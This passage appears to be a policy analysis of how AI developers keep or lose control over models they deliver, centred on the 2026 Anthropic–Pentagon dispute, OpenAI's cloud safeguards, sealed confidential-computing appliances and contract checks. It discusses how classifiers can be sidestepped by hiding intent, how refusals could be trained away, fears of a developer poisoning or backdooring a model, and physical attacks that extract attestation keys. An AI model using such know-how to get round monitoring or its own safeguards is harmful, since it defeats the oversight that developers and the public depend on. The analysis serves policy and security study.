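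In the example, that is the difference between a first-year loss of 55 and a loss of 5. Amodei had promised a smooth transition the day before, so Anthropic did not try to use the months when the Pentagon depended on it most as leverage. It had little to withhold anyway, because it could not switch off the copies already deployed. It could have refused new versions and support, but the United States was soon using Claude in a war with Iran, and abandoning its own country's forces then would have seriously harmed the company.

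The government's leverage came mostly from its power over Anthropic's other business, which did not depend on who held the weights. The contract it cancelled was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's value. More than a hundred corporate customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

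Talks continued after the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier he had described Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable risk, and the California court found it hard to reconcile the two statements. Michael may have seen the designation partly as a way to get better terms.

### "No kill switch"

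Hegseth had used two laws that Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, so it sued in California and Washington on 9 March. Both cases raised the question of what a developer can still do to a model on a classified network.

The government at first argued that the developer could interfere a great deal with its model. In his 2 March memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a war, and he accused the company of seeking an "operational veto". In a podcast interview that Ma describes, Michael added that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for example by deliberately training it to hallucinate. Government lawyers told the court in March that the Pentagon did not have to tolerate such a risk to critical systems.

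An Anthropic executive, Ramasamy, replied in a sworn statement that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote ‘kill switch’". According to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), he said that Anthropic's staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to change or disable a model, and that updates need the government's approval. In the brief of 22 April, Anthropic added that it can influence a model on a classified network only before deployment, and cannot see how the Pentagon uses it afterwards.

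These statements helped Anthropic's case, so the company had a reason to play down its control. But the government produced no evidence against them. The California court noted in its ruling of 27 August that the government had retreated from its claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

That admission is strong evidence of how little control Anthropic had kept, and it is uncomfortable for a company that wants its limits to be effective. If Pentagon staff had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic could not have blocked them and might never have known. It could have sued for breach of contract only if someone had told it about the breach.

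The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before supplying it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version, but they may not detect behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. At the hearing in Washington on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

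Judge Gregory Katsas connected this fear to the speed of progress. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports him saying it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one everyone knew the Pentagon would need in three months, because AI by then would be "totally different". On METR's estimate, time horizons grow about 1.8-fold in three months. A customer that wants the newest model has to trust the developer again with every version. The need for updates gives the developer leverage after a delivery, but it also gives a suspicious customer a reason to find another supplier.

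Delivering the weights would not remove this fear, because any hidden flaw would be in the files, whether they went to Amazon's servers or to a laboratory in a locked briefcase. A customer who could read the weights could examine the model more closely, but current methods cannot rule out hidden behaviour in a large model.

### The switch to other suppliers

The California judge, Rita Lin, blocked the measures against Anthropic that were before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. The appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk" of financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic therefore remained excluded from Pentagon contracts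 but could work with other agencies.

The Pentagon kept replacing Claude. On 10 September Michael estimated that about 90% of its classified work had moved, including everything on Palantir's Maven system, which had switched months earlier. The department's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products had passed at the start of September, and Vincent reported that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month.

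Michael claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He was defending his own decision, but whatever users thought, the department switched quickly. In January its leaders feared they could not do without Claude, and by September most of its classified work ran on other models. In the example's terms, the rival took a little over six months to install. Anthropic's leverage over the Pentagon was temporary, and a delivery of weights would mainly have made the department feel safer while it switched.

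On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for public criticism, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. But on 25 September the Washington court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. It held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The court also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

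The appeals court's decision may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in force when the appeals court decided.

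### How OpenAI kept more control

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems. The first two are close to the limits that Anthropic refused to drop.

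The contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", the wording it wanted. But the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to these rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not widen its rights by changing its own policy later.

On 2 March OpenAI announced extra wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including the use of personal data bought from companies, one of Amodei's main concerns. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

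OpenAI relies at least as much on how it supplies the model as on these words. It keeps the deployment in the cloud, with its own classifiers and cleared staff. It does not supply models without safety training, and it does not put its models on edge devices (computers outside the data centre, such as one inside a drone). If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

On paper, OpenAI can see at least some of what the Pentagon does, block some requests and withdraw the service. If the Pentagon ran its own air-gapped copy, OpenAI could no longer see what it did or block requests, and withdrawing the service would have almost no effect. OpenAI argues that its model cannot power fully autonomous weapons under this agreement because that would require deployment outside the cloud.

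OpenAI also criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. By that standard, its earlier delivery to Los Alamos looks weakly protected, unless OpenAI's cleared researchers can prevent misuse on site as well as its classifiers do in the cloud. The company could defend the difference in safeguards by pointing out that a weapons laboratory studying plutonium has less reason to surveil Americans or steer drones than the Pentagon does.

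The agreement may give OpenAI less control than the company's own description suggests. The description does not explain how OpenAI updates classifiers on a classified network or who reviews the requests they flag. A classifier also relies mainly on the text it receives, and an analyst who asks a model to match two lists of names need not reveal that the lists will be used to track people. According to the California court's description of a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the safety layer was "safety theater", though he had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

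If the safety stack works as OpenAI describes, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something it had said it could not accept from Anthropic. OpenAI's classifiers can presumably stop a request mid-operation, whereas the monitoring tool on Claude Gov could not block anything. The Pentagon may have expected few interruptions from a company that had agreed to use for all lawful purposes. It was also adding suppliers, so a failure by one would matter less. Lin's finding of retaliation suggests another explanation, that officials objected more to Anthropic's public criticism than to its controls. The appeals court did not accept that view.

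### Isolation or possession

A developer's ability to monitor users, block requests and switch off a model depends more on whether it can access the running system than on who owns the hardware storing the weights, as the two Pentagon deals show. A cloud company holds the weights in OpenAI's case and probably held most of them in Anthropic's, but OpenAI can access its running model, while Anthropic could not access Claude Gov.

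If a cloud company hosts an isolated copy of a model that the developer cannot reach, the developer might still ask the company to shut it down. But a company that sells the Pentagon far more than that one model would be reluctant to do so, especially during a war.

Readable weights still give the customer an important advantage over isolation alone, because they let it retrain the model. Even on a network that no Anthropic employee could enter, Claude could still refuse a request because of its training. Michael had feared such a refusal since January, and the appeals court treated Claude's built-in restrictions as significant. With readable weights, the Pentagon could have trained the refusals away, perhaps in breach of contract, and Anthropic would have had no way to notice.

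A developer that relies only on contract terms has already given up most of its control when it agrees to an isolated deployment, so it has less to lose from delivering the weights than a developer that relies on training.

Private customers are in a weaker position than the Pentagon in either case. Like the Pentagon, a bank that holds weights could break its contract without the developer seeing, but it cannot order other customers to stop dealing with the developer or threaten the developer with the Defense Production Act. If a breach came to light, the developer could sue the bank on roughly equal terms. The developer would therefore lose less bargaining power by delivering weights to a bank than to its own government, although the bank's copy would probably be easier to steal.

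### Should a vendor have a veto?

Pentagon officials think a developer should not have this leverage. During the talks with Anthropic, Michael described an "extremely dangerous" situation in which an AI agent suddenly stops working because of its maker's safeguards. "That's a risk I cannot take," he said, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'*. He insisted that the Pentagon's safeguards must override a company's, and that the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in Trump's first term, still applied.

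Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. After the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

A serious argument against the developer's leverage concerns democracy as well as reliability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate the Pentagon and change the law. Nobody elected Amodei or Sam Altman, and a company's policy may change with its owners or finances. People who agree with Anthropic about surveillance might still prefer that Congress decide, since another developer could use the same leverage for a purpose they dislike.

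The argument is strongest against a developer that can stop a model during an operation, because soldiers need to know that the tools they depend on will work. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, officers would have had to call Anthropic for permission, which would also have given the company a veto. But Anthropic seems to have offered the call as a way to allow exceptions to a limit that would otherwise have had none.

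This argument is less convincing against a limit that both sides write into a contract. A commander then knows in advance which tool to use for which job, and the Pentagon can buy a different tool for the jobs that Anthropic excludes. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers. It also claimed in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that its two exceptions had "not affected a single government mission to date". That claim is hard to check because the company could not see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude.

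When there is only one supplier, though, a contract limit is almost a veto. The Pentagon could not readily switch to another tool in January 2026, but by September it could. Having several suppliers resolved much of the officials' complaint without any delivery of weights.

The appeals court's reading of the law may still push developers to give up control. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this requires a hostile motive, but the majority disagreed, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. The majority took "deny" to mean merely declining to grant or allow something, and looked at what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that this reading makes a supply-chain risk of any contractor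 willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now put a supplier at risk. CCIA has an interest in protecting such terms, but Henderson's objection supports the same conclusion. If the ruling stands and a later defence secretary dislikes what OpenAI's classifiers block, even those classifiers might count against the company.

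A developer in that position might offer the weights to prove that it holds no veto. Anthropic's experience suggests that this would not be enough. The designation stayed in place even though Anthropic could not interfere with its deployed models and the government had largely stopped claiming that it could. With readable weights, the Pentagon could have removed Claude's refusals, but it would still have had to decide whether to trust Anthropic with the next version.

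## Can technical and contractual limits keep a delivery an exception?

A developer can avoid handing over readable weights by putting the model in a machine that the customer can use but not open. This would address most of the reasons customers give for wanting a model on site, though a capable state could probably break into the machine. If the customer gets readable weights, the developer can check very little of what the customer promised in the contract. A published test for exceptions would probably rule out delivery to a bank but allow delivery to a close ally.

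### How a sealed appliance is meant to work

Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, says they are not yet practical for AI models. Readable weights therefore have to exist in the customer's building. The usual safeguard is confidential computing, which confines them to a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that even the operating system cannot read. Google uses this technology to run Gemini on Nvidia's Blackwell chips at customers' sites.

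Google's appliance may differ in its details, but the general design works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its systems. It keeps the key in a key service, a separate system that only guards keys. The encrypted files are useless on their own, so they can sit on ordinary disks.
2. When the appliance starts, its hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs a report of the result with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in. This step is called attestation.
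3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the software the developer approved. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only this protected environment can open. In the version that Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes, the two sides check each other first.
4. The appliance decrypts the weights inside protected memory and passes them to the AI chips. Blackwell systems encrypt the links between the main processor and the AI chips, and each AI chip holds back its own keys until the checks succeed, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.
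5. Questions go in and answers come out through a narrow channel. The customer's administrators can restart the machine, but they cannot open the weights.

Customers also need protection, because the approved software could secretly copy their questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that everyone involved be able to read the source code. Each party can then build the software from that code and check that the result matches what is on the machine.

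Dave Driggers, whose company Cirrascale sells the single-server version of Gemini, told VentureBeat that the model sits only in memory that needs power, so "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone". That is true of any program in a computer's working memory, including o3 while it runs on Venado. Whether a copy survives depends on what remains on the disks. If an encrypted copy stays on site, the appliance can start again once it gets a key, but if nothing stays, a power cut would leave an air-gapped bank without a model until someone brought a new copy.

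Driggers, who sells the product, did not explain how such a site recovers from an ordinary power cut. He said Cirrascale provides a new version of Gemini by wiping the old server and replacing it with another, though customers who allow a brief private connection to Google can load the new version that way. If someone tampers with the machine, he said, it shuts down, records a marker and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

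A sealed appliance may also let customers retrain a model whose weights they can't read. Hecht, in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, wrote that the hardware protects customers' fine-tuning data as well as their prompts. Buck made the same claim a year later in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*. Both work for Nvidia, and neither described what retraining Google allows. If the appliance accepts secret documents as training data, it removes one of the better reasons for customers to hold the weights themselves. The developer could still block training that removes the model's refusals, and a customer like the Pentagon might want that kind of training most.

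The seal protects the weights but does little to stop misuse. Dell advertises a flat licence for each Gemini server, with no usage tracking. Google could build filters into the approved software, where the customer could not remove them, and SiliconANGLE reported that the product includes tools for detecting harmful content. But Google can't adapt the filters on an air-gapped machine to a new jailbreak until the next update.

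### Where the seal can break

In 2025 researchers demonstrated two attacks that extract secrets from protected environments by attaching a device to a machine's main memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a proper fix requires changes to the processor. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so a guarded data centre resists these attacks better than an ordinary office. This is a problem for a sealed appliance, because it stands in a room owned by the customer it is supposed to keep out.

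Chip makers generally don't promise to stop physical attacks, though *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that they should. The most damaging loss would be the secret key that signs the attestation report. With that key, an attacker could make an unprotected computer look like a genuine appliance and request the weights. *πCreds* (2026), a paper on a related use of the technology, notes that extracting the key is practical and makes attestation worthless. Reading the memory packaged with the AI chip is harder. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, points out that opening the package would probably destroy the chip.

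Software can fail too. In their July 2026 agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues judged that even the most advanced systems of this kind depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. As with custodians, small risks add up. If a system has 40 components and each has a 0.5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one is about 18%.

According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND expects a protected environment at SL4 and SL5 to resist physical attack, generate and keep the encryption key inside itself, and run only audited and signed code. An appliance built on current chips seems to fail the first requirement. It would probably stop a dishonest bank employee and most criminals, but not an intelligence service that can take a machine apart in its own laboratory.

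With most customers, then, the appliance preserves the loosest version of the norm, "no copy that a customer can read". An appliance in the customer's building breaks the stricter version, "no copy under a customer's control". An appliance in one of Cirrascale's data centres arguably preserves that version too, because the customer controls neither the building nor the power.

### Secure weight modules

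Gekker and colleagues propose a sturdier device, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. It would run no general-purpose software, so it would have no operating system or drivers to attack. Its chip would carry out only the operations needed to answer questions, and a separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything else. The manufacturer or developer could write the weights to memory only once, and fixed circuits would keep them apart from the area that handles questions and answers.

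Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that a chip with so few functions is secure, which they can't hope to do for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors. The leaders and experts consulted for the agenda ranked the module eighth in importance among their security priorities and confidential computing fourth. Some of the people who wrote the agenda work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, so the agenda's support for confidential computing isn't independent of the earlier paper.

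Nobody can buy such a module yet. Leading firms estimate that protection against tampering by a powerful state will take between 18 months and four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. The existing American standard for tamper-resistant hardware was not designed to address such attackers. The module would also have to run large models without slowing them much, and Gekker and colleagues suggest keeping the slowdown below 10%.

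Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The module could return less detail with each answer or hide the model's reasoning, but either would make the model less useful to an honest customer. The module could also check for suspicious patterns of questions. A developer that hosts its model can do this itself and close the customer's account, whereas an air-gapped customer could collect millions of answers without the developer noticing. Gekker and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

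If someone builds the module, even a delivery to an allied intelligence service would satisfy the norm of "no copy that a customer can read." It would still violate stricter versions of the norm, because the customer could hold the machine and cut off the developer's access to it.

### Privacy without moving the model

Many companies care more about who sees their data than about where the model runs. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring businesses that used Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, so it could spot misuse spread over many sessions. Many businesses declined to use the model, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

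OpenAI responded on 19 August by previewing Private Safety Processing, described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Approved business customers could already have OpenAI discard their prompts and answers after each request. But OpenAI's filters then had to judge each request alone, so they could miss a cyberattack split into many requests that look innocent.

Under the new system, the customer keeps the content in storage it controls. Software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of the activity it finds. The customer receives the full alert and can share the underlying text if it wants to appeal.

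The software still has to read the text to find a pattern, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* criticized both companies in August for not explaining how the software could do this without giving them access to the text. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team working on this, suggested confidential computing and attestation. This would use the sealed appliance's technology in reverse, with the hardware keeping the developer's staff from accessing the customer's data. Tetali listed appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems.

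OpenAI has since published a technical white paper. The company's terms leave it some discretion over data retention. By November, OpenAI had reserved the right in its developer documentation to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. It may also keep content that its classifiers flag, and let staff read it, to investigate or prevent severe misuse.

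Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It designed the system with more than 100 customers and consulted every American bank considered important to the global financial system. These banks are among the customers best placed to demand weights. Wells Fargo said it got "exactly what we asked for", which was to keep its logs under its own keys while Anthropic runs the detection. Anthropic chose which comments to publish, and a bank may have asked for more in private. Still, this is better evidence of what large banks want than Driggers's prediction that they would soon buy appliances.

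Neither system moves the weights, so both preserve "no copy under a customer's control" and "no copy that a customer can read". But they can't replace every delivery, because prompts must still travel to a hosted model, which is impossible from an air-gapped network. A US order like the one in June would also still cut off foreign users.

Location can also be a problem, because OpenAI offers processing inside a chosen region only for the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, according to its documentation. A British or Singaporean customer can have its data stored at home, but OpenAI may process it abroad. The documentation lists three models for the Emirates, the newest being GPT-5.6 Luna, so hosted copies of their weights are presumably already there.

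### Contract limits and how to check them

A customer that does receive a copy will sign a contract, and the developer can write almost any limit into it. OpenAI's standard terms for software on customers' machines already forbid passing it on and require deletion at the end. Checking is much easier for a sealed appliance that has to ask the developer for a key than for readable files on an air-gapped network:

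| Limit | Check on an appliance that needs the developer's key | Check on readable files on an air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|
| Named sites | The key service answers only listed machines; a visitor confirms where they stand | Inspectors compare the machines on site with a list |
| No onward transfer | Little need: a copy of the encrypted files is useless without the key | Inspectors read the records of disks and files leaving the network; a hidden mark in each customer's copy could identify the source of a leak |
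| Older models only | The developer controls what it ships | The developer controls what it ships |
| Expiry date | The key service stops issuing keys, so the copy ends at the next restart | Inspectors look for the files after the date |
| Deletion at the end | The developer destroys every copy of the key | Inspectors watch the customer destroy the disks |
| Register of copies | The key service logs every request for the key | The customer keeps the register and inspectors check samples |

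Inspectors can't use the checks in the last column to show that no other copy exists. A hidden mark helps only after a leaked copy turns up, and retraining might make it harder to detect. Backups are a particular danger. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can defeat even a well-built seal.

An air-gapped appliance falls in between. It can't reach the developer's key service, so it has to hold the key itself or get it from a visitor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for especially risky models the key service should stay offline except when someone needs to load the weights. A developer could adapt this idea by sending a cleared employee with the key each time an appliance restarts. The visits would give the developer a record of the copies in use. The developer could also end a copy by refusing to send anyone, but the copy would keep running until the machine lost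 power.

A ministry might refuse that arrangement because an expiry date that works gives the developer the same power to stop the model that Pentagon officials objected to in Anthropic's case. A foreign ministry would also worry that a US order could stop the visits. If the date is only a contract term, the ministry avoids both problems, but the developer has little protection.

### Who could inspect a classified site?

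Gekker and colleagues recommend assessors with security clearances, strict rules for handling what they learn, and tiers of disclosure. These recommendations are for audits of AI companies, but a developer could ask a customer to accept the same terms. They also point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two full-time inspectors at each site with an operating reactor. A resident inspector would be more likely to notice an unrecorded disk than an inspector who visits once a year.

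The inspector would only need to send the developer a short statement each quarter saying whether the customer is keeping each term, without revealing any secrets. OpenAI's new system is similarly meant to report only a category and a severity. OpenAI already has researchers with clearances who could do the inspections at Los Alamos. But an OpenAI employee would be judging one of the company's most prestigious customers, and Gekker and colleagues want auditors to be independent, to rotate and to stay out of advisory work.

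An ally's laboratory would be harder to inspect than Los Alamos. A British weapons laboratory, for example, would have to admit American inspectors or find a British body that OpenAI trusts. A bank would be easier to inspect, because outside auditors and regulators already examine its systems.

### Why an age limit is easier to enforce

A rule that the developer delivers only older models requires no inspections, because the developer applies it before delivery. Outsiders can check compliance whenever a customer names the model it received. The rule also limits the damage if any other promise is broken, because a stolen or copied model will be closer in capability to models anyone can download.

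The rule's six-month wait would have delayed the delivery to Los Alamos from May 2025 until at least October, since OpenAI's documentation dates its o3 version to 16 April 2025.

The length of the wait is hard to choose. At the pace METR estimates, a customer that waits six months gets a model with about a third of the newest one's time horizon. If the wait is longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models, the customer could download an open model that is at least as good. An age limit therefore works best for customers that can't use the leading open models, such as an American weapons laboratory that doesn't trust Chinese ones. It would be least acceptable to a cyber defence agency, which needs the newest model.

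### A published test for exceptions

A developer could also announce in advance what a customer must show before it gets readable weights. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published safety policy contains such a test. A simple version might have three conditions:

- An independent assessor has found that the site protects weights to a stated standard, such as RAND's SL4.
- The customer has shown that neither a hosted copy nor a sealed appliance can do the work.
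- The developer publishes the reason for each exception and keeps the total below a fixed number.

The cap matters because the total risk keeps growing even when each new customer adds only a little.

Los Alamos might not pass. The laboratory has guards, clearances and an air gap, but it has no public rating, and its administrators can probably read the files. On the second condition, it could argue in May 2025 that nuclear data had to stay on its premises and that no sealed product was yet on general sale. Google began selling one that August. If Los Alamos asked OpenAI for a newer model today, it would have to explain why OpenAI could not build a similar appliance, and its only good answer might be that it wants to retrain the model freely.

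A large bank would probably fail the first two conditions. Vetting its staff would be hard, and showing that hosting cannot meet its needs would be harder still, now that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to let it encrypt its logs with its own keys. If the law forbids data from leaving a country that has no suitable data centre, a sealed appliance would still be enough. As hosting and sealing improve, the test becomes harder to pass even if its wording stays the same.

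A British weapons laboratory, however, resembles Los Alamos so closely that if one passes the test, the other should too. The test can still work, because few allies have such laboratories and the developer can set the cap accordingly.

The June 2026 order creates a larger problem, because an ally could argue that hosting cannot meet any foreign government's needs when Washington can cut it off. If that argument is valid under the test, every friendly defence ministry meets the second condition. If it isn't, allies will see the rule as one that covers only American needs.

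A sealed appliance that holds its own key would be a reasonable compromise. It would keep running after an export order, and the ally still couldn't read the weights without breaking the seal. But the developer would give up the expiry date and the ability to switch the model off. A ministry that mainly fears being cut off should accept this arrangement, although it would still depend on American export licences.

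A determined customer could also pressure the developer, since the developer would apply the test itself. Anthropic has already dropped one such condition, its clause on third-party environments. Writing the test into the developer's official safety framework would help somewhat, because California could then fine the developer for breaking it. But the fine would be small compared with a large Pentagon contract, and the developer could avoid it by changing the framework first.

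The test would still make a quiet concession harder. A developer that waived it for a favoured customer would have to break or rewrite a public rule, and its other customers would notice. In negotiations, the developer could also tell a large customer that the rule requires it to refuse. That argument works only while rivals also refuse, and one developer's test does not bind the others.
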